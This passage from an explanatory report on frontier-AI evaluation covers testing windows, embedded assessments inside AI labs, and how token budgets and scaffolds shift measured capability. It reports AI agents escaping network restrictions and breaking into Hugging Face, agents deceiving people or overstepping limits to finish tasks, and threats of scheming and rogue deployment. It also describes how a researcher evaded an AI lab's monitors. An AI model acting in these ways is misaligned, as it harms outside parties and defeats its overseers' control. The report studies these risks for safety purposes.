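| Standard | Custom elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some testing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full testing by experts, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next, so the models that most need the slow tests also need several rounds of testing in a row. The institute called this system a work in progress and did not yet know how often the quick tests miss something the slower ones would find.

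The studies with human participants, called uplift studies, compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Testers have to find tasks that are harmless but informative about harm. They also have to recruit people with the right level of expertise, decide how much time to give them, and make sure they are trying. The institute considers such studies too slow to run for every dangerous capability. It uses them to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then tracks that ability with automated tests. This is close to OpenAI's approach of checking its automated tests with occasional deep dives.

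Trials of laboratory skill are even harder to speed up. Testers can use written questions to check whether a model can identify why an experiment failed, but they have to watch novices try to fix it to find out whether a novice could. Cell cultures grow at their own pace, and a participant who ruins a sample has to start again. With more money, testers can study more participants at once and get a more precise answer, but each participant still needs the same number of days.

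Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 give some reason not to rely on quicker tests alone. The model did better than Opus 4.5 across a suite of biology tasks, but in an uplift trial with experts it was slightly less helpful, and critical errors were slightly more common in the participants' work. The differences in the trial were small, so this is weak evidence. Anthropic included the trial in its pre-release assessment, but an outside group with a week of access would have struggled to run one.

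### What testers can prepare before they get the model

Developers can fairly reply that much of this work is preparation, which testers could finish before the window opens. That is true of some part of almost every step:

| Step | Possible before access | Needs the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tasks | Write and debug tasks, time people on them, test older models | The runs themselves |
| Read transcripts | Train readers, build monitors for cheating | Reading the new runs |
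| Sort the failures | Agree on categories, practice on older models | Judging which failures are fixable in this model |
| Repair the scaffold and rerun | Build several scaffolds | Adapting them to the model's habits |
| Test whatever looked odd | Build tools for writing tests quickly | Noticing the oddity, designing and running the test |
| Consult experts | Recruit them, write scoring guides | Their work with the model |
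| Study people using the model | Design the study, recruit participants | The sessions with the model |

Evaluators already do much of this. METR's guidelines call for rehearsing the whole procedure on an older model. They also suggest trying it on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the testers can bring the ability out. The AI Security Institute built its own testing software and regularly runs its tests on public models to have a baseline for new ones. Evaluators also use what they learn from one model to prepare for the next.

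But preparation works best when the new model resembles the old ones. The scaffold changes that helped o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR would probably not have found them by practicing on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So whether a short window is enough depends partly on how much the new model differs from earlier ones, and testers can't be sure of that until they have spent some time with it.

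Testers could do much of the slow work on early checkpoints, before the final testing window. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without safety training, and took all their scores into account. Outside testers could also use early versions to find bugs in their setup and learn how the model tends to behave.

Testers would still need to check their conclusions on the final version of the model. Anthropic found that some checkpoints did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomy. In OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, a near-final version solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges and the final one 43.0%. Testers can quickly repeat an automated test like that, but repeating an uplift study would take weeks, so they would have to judge whether the earlier result still applied.

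Some of the preparation also depends on the developer. METR's comparison of o1-preview with other models on AI research tasks was imprecise because of problems with the speed of METR's connection to the model. Outside testers also can't easily book experts or participants if they don't know when they will get access. The reply about preparation is much stronger when it comes from a developer that gives testers early notice, early checkpoints and a working connection.

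METR's guidelines suggest two ways to check afterwards whether an evaluation was good enough. A second team could try to elicit significantly more capability from the same model, or the evaluators could compare their projections with what the model later proved able to do. If second teams rarely elicited much more, that would be good evidence that short windows are enough for measuring capabilities. Evaluators could do much of this without the developer's help, because they can keep testing a model after its public release, though usually without the special versions that some of them get beforehand.

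## The case that access inside the company matters more than the final window

Some evaluators think outside testing of a nearly finished model comes too late, even if the window is much longer. By then, the developer's staff have often been using earlier versions to write code and run experiments, which may already have done harm. Testers who see only the model also can't tell how well the company monitors it or how staff respond when something goes wrong. These evaluators want embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access like an employee's.

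### What a test of the final checkpoint misses

Apollo Research gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), and credits others with making them earlier. One is that some of the worst harm could happen during internal use, often long before release. A misaligned model might corrupt the training of its successor or start a rogue deployment, in which a group of AI agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

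Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model and on how people respond to an alarm. The same model could be fairly safe in a company that does this well and dangerous in one that does it badly, but a test of the model alone would give it the same score in both.

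Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, which had already kept it from assessing Claude Opus 4.6. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals, to deal with this problem.

But evaluation awareness is also a reason to allow more time for testing, as Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 showed. The think tank IAPS likewise finds in *Evaluation Awareness* that outside evaluators such as Apollo, METR and CAISI lack both the time and the model access they need for rigorous testing.

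The argument about internal use is harder to answer by lengthening the testing window, but it applies mainly to models that act against their developers' wishes. If the threat is a novice seeking help with a biological weapon, most of the danger comes from the released model, so testers still need to measure that model and its safeguards even if they have access inside the company.

### Assessing the whole training run

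In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine how a model develops during post-training, the later training that shapes its behavior. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

Apollo thinks a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and testers understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations. Both conditions might hold by the end of training but not earlier. For example, an early checkpoint might reason openly about gaming its training, and further training might then remove the visible reasoning but leave the goal. Weeks of work on the final checkpoint could miss what a simple test of the early one would have found.

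Apollo is very uncertain about this, though it considers it likely that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside controlled experiments, so it is also unclear how to test for one, even with perfect access. Apollo therefore suggests building up through three levels of access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, evaluators test versions of the model from throughout post-training. The developer can run the tests and return the transcripts, or it can give evaluators direct access so that they can follow up on odd results.
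- In data inspections, evaluators examine what the model learned from, including its recorded attempts at training tasks. Scheming in an artificial test is worrying, but it is much worse if the model schemed on real training tasks and the training rewarded it.
- In process reviews, the developer shares a record of what went wrong during training and what it changed in response. Each change may be reasonable. But if staff retrain the model whenever they see alarming reasoning, they may end up teaching it to write reassuring reasoning.

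Developers already do some of this themselves. OpenAI, for example, tests checkpoints during development. Apollo has the impression that such alignment work is very rushed, and that developers have little commercial reason to look for problems that don't show in the product. Even a thorough developer could not easily convince outsiders, because the evidence is confidential.

Pre-release tests need a nearly final model, so each extra day of testing can delay the release. Apollo also expects the proposal to avoid this delay, because evaluators can assess a training run while it is still going on. Evaluators would probably spend far more calendar time on a model than they do now, but little of it would fall in the final window.

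### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) uses the incident as its main example of what pre-release testing leaves out. According to METR's August 2026 report on the incident, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores.

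Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since the models harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing them internally. A final window of six months would have helped no more than one of six days. Waiting longer before release would have helped only if OpenAI had also kept the models out of its own risky tests until outsiders had examined them.

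Tests of earlier models could still have given some warning, as when OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined to overstep than its predecessor. But such tests measure a model's tendency to overstep and can't show whether the company's containment will hold when hundreds of agents act on it.

It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have prevented the break-in, because they would have had to examine the right test environment beforehand. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of its systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents of a different kind, in which models in hacking tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into other organizations' systems. Embedded evaluators can miss problems outside their assignment.

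The incident is better evidence that outsiders can help after something goes wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) had been disappointed that OpenAI's own report left most of the open questions unanswered, but found the outsiders' report far more revealing.

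Charnock and colleagues had only six days inside the company, and they report that they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More days would have helped with the analysis, but only OpenAI could have given them access to the model and the infrastructure data.

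### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried to assess whole companies before the break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

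METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

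The evidence on each part was mixed:

| Part of the case | Evidence for concern | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents finished some software projects that take experts days or weeks | They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
| Motive | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or seem to finish | METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
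| Opportunity | Monitors varied in quality, and an expert could disable or fool some of them | Monitors caught many cases, and most hard tasks still required reasoning that people could read |

Some of the evidence about monitors came from the three weeks inside Anthropic. The METR researcher, playing a misaligned model, got past the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR thought a current model would find it very hard to get past them, because it plans in text that monitors can read. METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outside tester with access only to the model would have been very unlikely to find it, however long the testing window.

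METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier work needed. For misalignment, it considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at release. Its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supports this, since that evaluation did not cover sabotage inside OpenAI. But METR's confidence in monitoring still rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look readable.

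METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In the autumn it also published a narrower study of Anthropic alone, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report on the risks from its models, along with extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 15 models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research. An outsider with only a finished model could hardly have judged whether the threshold had been crossed, because that depends on how much AI is speeding up research inside the company.

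### From the pledges to the first agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support.

On September 18, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have the same access as the senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and to be able to talk privately with other relevant staff. They also wanted evaluators to keep editorial control, be protected from retaliation, and be able to publish their evidence after a narrow, time-limited redaction process. Charnock and colleagues, most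 of them at the research group GovAI, wanted the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing or internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
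| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some published |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |

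These periods are much longer than most pre-release testing windows. The people who argue that access matters more than time have therefore negotiated for both, which will make it hard to tell how much each contributed to their findings.

The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

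Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the public will only get results about models that OpenAI has released. This restriction seems especially important because the main reason to work inside a company is that models can do harm there before release. Transluce will still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them.

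*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo accepted limits on what else it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

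In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, without mentioning that pledge. He hopes the pilots will lead to the fuller access Altman pledged.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the most basic objection in its title and raises the question of how to make sure the results of this access are useful. An evaluator could spend months in a company's offices, read thousands of documents and still be unable to tell whether its models are safe.

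Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts much of this. Embedded evaluations may not amount to much, it warns, if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo's solution is to have evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. It lists four in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

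1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This makes the work more useful, since finding one clear attempt at subversion is enough to disprove the third claim. Confirming that no attempt took place is much harder, because evaluators would need to know that their search would have found one. That depends on the fourth claim, which may be the hardest to establish.

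METR had the same difficulty in its best-informed work at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it, so even more access would probably not have resolved the uncertainty.

Readers of that assessment have even less evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, and it described which kinds of evidence were missing.

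*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shallower METR review from two weeks earlier, had no redactions. It was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Readers of the deeper review had to take more of METR's judgment on trust. That may still be better than taking the company's word, but only if the evaluators are independent and competent.

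### Security, secrets and staff

Giving evaluators access from outside the company also gives attackers more systems to target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information but considered both incidents near-misses. Charnock and colleagues argue that it is safer for evaluators to work on-site than to have sensitive access over the internet, because the developer can supply the computers and control what leaves the building.

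On-site evaluators also learn more secrets, sometimes by accident. Apollo Research distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and information that fits in a few sentences, such as an algorithmic trick. A developer can keep bulk data on its own machines and limit how much leaves them, but an evaluator can remember a trick, so the developer has to rely on non-disclosure agreements and perhaps a waiting period before the evaluator can join a competitor. Banks and their regulators have long used similar arrangements.

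Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If evaluators run those tests on a developer's machines, staff there might see the questions, and a later model might be trained on them.

Moving the tests inside the company does not make them safe, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but outside testers make mistakes too. OpenAI describes a hacking test by Irregular that accidentally had internet access. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site.

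Few organizations can do embedded assessments, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some may have to move staff from pre-release testing to do them. If so, better access could mean less testing of the final model in the short run.

### Evaluators who need their hosts

Evaluators need a company's permission to work inside it, and METR is unusually open in the Frontier Risk Report about how this affected its work. Until a company approved non-public information for the report, it could have left the four-company pilot without the public knowing. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements.

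Money can create similar pressure. Transluce, like METR, takes no payment for this work, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, but credits the company for reportedly turning the offer down.

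As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that allows them takes on legal and reputational risks that its competitors can avoid. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could make developers less willing to take part or give deep access. They want evaluators to report serious unresolved problems to the company's board and eventually to a government body, which would make it harder for a company to hide a bad finding.

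The OpenAI pilots could provide better evidence on whether access inside the company matters more than the final window. The most useful reports would list each serious problem the evaluators found, when in development it first appeared, and whether a tester with only the finished model could have found it. If a few more weeks of ordinary testing would have revealed most of the problems, the case for longer windows would be stronger than Apollo suggests.

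## How much more a model can do when testers spend more effort

Evaluators inside a company can underestimate what its models can do, just as outsiders can. How much time they need to avoid this depends on how far a typical result falls short and on what closes the gap. If more computing power closes it, a developer could buy enough to get a good measurement in a few days. If skilled people have to study each new model, the testing period has to be long enough for their work.

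### Hacking tests with larger budgets

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to raise its token budget, since an attempt that runs out of tokens normally counts as a failure.

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget and showed no sign of leveling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

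The 59% gain is almost certainly relative. At 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on the corporate network. A gain of 59 percentage points would raise that average to nearly 29 steps, but the best single run completed only 22. A relative gain of 59% would raise it to between 15 and 16. This is a large improvement for something that needs no technical skill from the attacker, but newer models made a bigger difference. With the same 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, averaged only 1.7 steps, compared with 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

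Averages also don't show whether a model can finish the attack, which might be the result that worries a developer most. UK AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model the institute tested could complete the corporate network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks, however many times the model tried.

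UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports a similar result on shorter tasks. UK AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after spending between 10 million and 50 million tokens. The average success rate may have risen by a different amount. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes.

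An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which a government institute and many criminals can afford. Harder tasks and more repeats raise the cost quickly, but money is probably not the main obstacle to using a realistic token budget in tests of this kind.

### Why a score needs its token budget

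On a log-linear curve, every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If *x* is the token budget and *s* the success rate, then *s* = *a* + *b* × log₂(*x*), where *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* is the gain from one doubling. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the curve between those points is log-linear, each fivefold increase adds 12.5 points:

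| Token budget | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 250 million (if the trend continues) | 42.5% |

The first 12.5-point gain took 8 million extra tokens, the second took 40 million, and the third took 200 million. If the developer's warning threshold were 25%, the model would look safe in a test with 10 million tokens but cross the threshold in a test with 50 million. Both scores would be correct, so a reader would need to know the token budget to interpret either one.

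In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the smooth curve as an average over tasks that behave quite differently. Successful attempts at any one task tend to need a similar number of tokens, so the success rate rises steeply around that number. These rises happen at different budgets for different tasks, and their average can look like a straight line. To predict what a larger budget will add, testers therefore need to know which unsolved tasks the model is close to solving.

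Tasks that take people longer usually need more tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, UK AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured time horizon. For the best models, UK AISI's time horizon, which requires an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

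The 14-hour figure is rough. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. The best models solved nearly all of those six even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI kept that low limit because without it the models succeeded too often to calculate a time horizon from their results. A low token budget can be sensible for comparing models over time, but it's a poor way to find out the most a model can do.

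Budgets can change which model looks most capable. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software, limits the cost of each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when the limit was raised from $5 to $10. It did worse than other models on small budgets because its tokens cost more, but it could do best with a large enough budget.

Readers often can't make this correction themselves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at 61 published descriptions of how developers, benchmark authors and leaderboards had run their tests, and found no token limit in 42 of them.

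### Seven benchmarks compared

McFadyen and most of the co-authors work at UK AISI. Their paper is the broadest test of whether the gains extend beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task with the same simple scaffold. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right. They also reused UK AISI's results on two hacking benchmarks.

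The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that testers commonly use to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own point scale. The last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
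| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench's total gain was small, but its budget rose by little more than a third. Each doubling of the budget raised scores almost as much as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks because it rests on only 12 tasks and the gains varied widely between models.

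A flat curve may also mean only that one long attempt is a poor way to use the tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded, the average on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, where solutions take longer to work out, splitting the budget added only 3 points.

Scoring a model on its best of ten attempts makes sense only if the user can recognize the best one. A hacker can see whether an attack got into the system, but a novice with ten different explanations of a failed laboratory experiment may not know which to follow. The right number of attempts, like the right budget, therefore depends on the threat model.

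### METR's flatter curve

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, raising the token budget beyond 5 million brought modest gains. METR concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets. In February 2026, METR also raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, and the model's time horizon barely changed (METR, 2026).

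METR drew the curve from the full runs instead of running separate tests at each budget, and counted every run still unfinished at a given budget as a failure. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objected that curves like this show what happens when testers cut an agent off early. An agent that knew it had only 5 million tokens might have planned differently and submitted sooner.

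This criticism is fair, but it strengthens METR's result. If the method understates what a model can do on a small budget, it overstates the benefit of a large one, and METR still found little benefit. The problem could be bigger for UK AISI's curves, which also come from long runs, though UK AISI credits a model as soon as it solves the task.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement. UK AISI's hacking results include GPT-5.1 Codex, which is closely related to the model METR tested. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models, including this one, were still improving at 50 million tokens, though they counted gains as small as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement.

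Task length probably explains more. Most of METR's tasks take people much less time than the corporate network attack, which UK AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. If long tasks need more tokens, scores on a suite with few long tasks will level off early. METR's curve may therefore show that 5 million tokens were enough for most of its suite, but not what the model could do with 100 million on a longer project.

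The effect of a larger budget also depends on whether the model learns if it has succeeded. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the model finds out and can keep trying if it has failed. In METR's tests, the model has to decide when its work is good enough to submit, and it can't use any leftover tokens after that. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't.

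Spending tokens on more attempts, rather than on one long attempt, can keep raising a model's best score after a single attempt has leveled off. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr, who works at METR, recalls that this happened on RE-Bench, METR's suite of AI research tasks. A single attempt typically plateaued, but the best result kept improving as METR added attempts, long after the team had expected it to stop. A scaffold could reproduce that gain by making several attempts in turn and keeping the best, because the model has access to its score on these tasks. joelbkr writes that METR does not yet know where the limits are.

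A budget of a few million tokens is probably too small for recent models on hard hacking tasks, but may be enough for programming tasks of an hour or two. Testers can't tell from a single score whether the budget was large enough, so they have to check whether scores were still rising with more tokens when they stopped.

### What people add

A larger budget helps only if the model uses it. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved attempts without feedback ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, before it ran out of tokens. On PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to train a small model, joelbkr notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several OpenAI models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Testers have to notice when a model stops early and change the prompt or the scaffold.

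Even UK AISI's gains from computing power depended on some engineering. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so UK AISI used a tool that summarized earlier work to make room for more. UK AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, Davidson and co-authors found in 2023 that some elicitation techniques improved results by as much as training with 10 to 100 times more compute would have. Those models were much weaker than today's, and recent comparisons of scaffolds show smaller differences.

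In February 2026, METR published one of the more direct comparisons. It tested the two general scaffolds it usually uses, ReAct and Triframe, against Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest several actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. METR repeatedly resampled its results to account for chance in which tasks were in the suite. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

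The specialized scaffolds may have done no better because they are meant for people who check the work as it goes along. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after finding that its solution was poor.

A poorly matched scaffold can lower a model's measured performance by far more than a well-matched one raises it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter time horizon in Codex than in METR's scaffold. The two runs used somewhat different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a tester with only Codex would probably have badly underestimated the model. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the best scaffold can vary by model.

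Some scaffolds score higher partly because they are faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, found that more than half of failed attempts had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent. With a longer time limit, most of the gap between scaffolds closed. For gaps of this kind, testers can use more computing power instead of skilled work on the scaffold.

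By reading transcripts, METR's staff found faults that more computing power would not have fixed. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. A model with ten times the tokens could still have lost credit this way every time. In another METR evaluation, o1-preview caught up with the best public model once staff had adapted the scaffold, a result that a larger budget alone might not have produced.

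Finding such faults takes up much of METR's time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs behind a time horizon should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because of repairs, reruns and checks for cheating. The extra time makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't necessarily raise the score by much.

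### How testers avoid fitting the test

The more testers adjust prompts and scaffolds, the more likely they are to find something that works only on the tasks they are using. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and the testers try 20 new prompts, none of which changes that chance. By luck alone, the best of the 20 would score about 53% on average. The testers might report a 13-point gain from elicitation that would disappear on new tasks.

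UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the institute's checklist for avoiding mistakes like this. Researchers choose a proper baseline to measure improvement against, decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They also have to prevent data leakage, in which information about the test tasks gets into the material they use for tuning, and allow for differences between the practice tasks and the test tasks. For instance, a scaffold tuned on short web attacks may be a poor choice for long network attacks.

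Researchers report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. This saves colleagues from repeating the failures and shows how many techniques the team tried before finding the best one. In the example above, a reader who knew about the other 19 prompts would have good reason to doubt the 13 points.

To avoid giving up too early, researchers using the checklist also look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. UK AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that are still changing, so a new team can't expect to get the full benefit just by following the list.

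METR also tunes on separate practice tasks, and its older guidelines include a check for overfitting. If a model does much better on the practice tasks than on the test, METR suggests running a version of the agent that is less closely tuned to the practice tasks. If that version does better on the test, the extra tuning was lowering the result. Overfitting can therefore make testers underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

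### Separating skill from computing power

None of these studies measures how much a skilled team improves a model's performance once the model has a large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget but used one scaffold. METR compared scaffolds but tried a larger budget for only one. *Benchmarks as Software* came closest by varying both, but it compared existing products, not scaffolds that experts had adapted to each model.

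A better experiment would give two teams the same checkpoint. One would use an unmodified standard scaffold, at budgets from perhaps 2 million to 100 million tokens, and try both single long attempts and several shorter ones. The other would spend two or three weeks reading transcripts and improving the prompts, tools and scaffold, using only practice tasks. Both teams would then run the same unseen test tasks at the same budgets, and an outsider would correct scoring faults for both.

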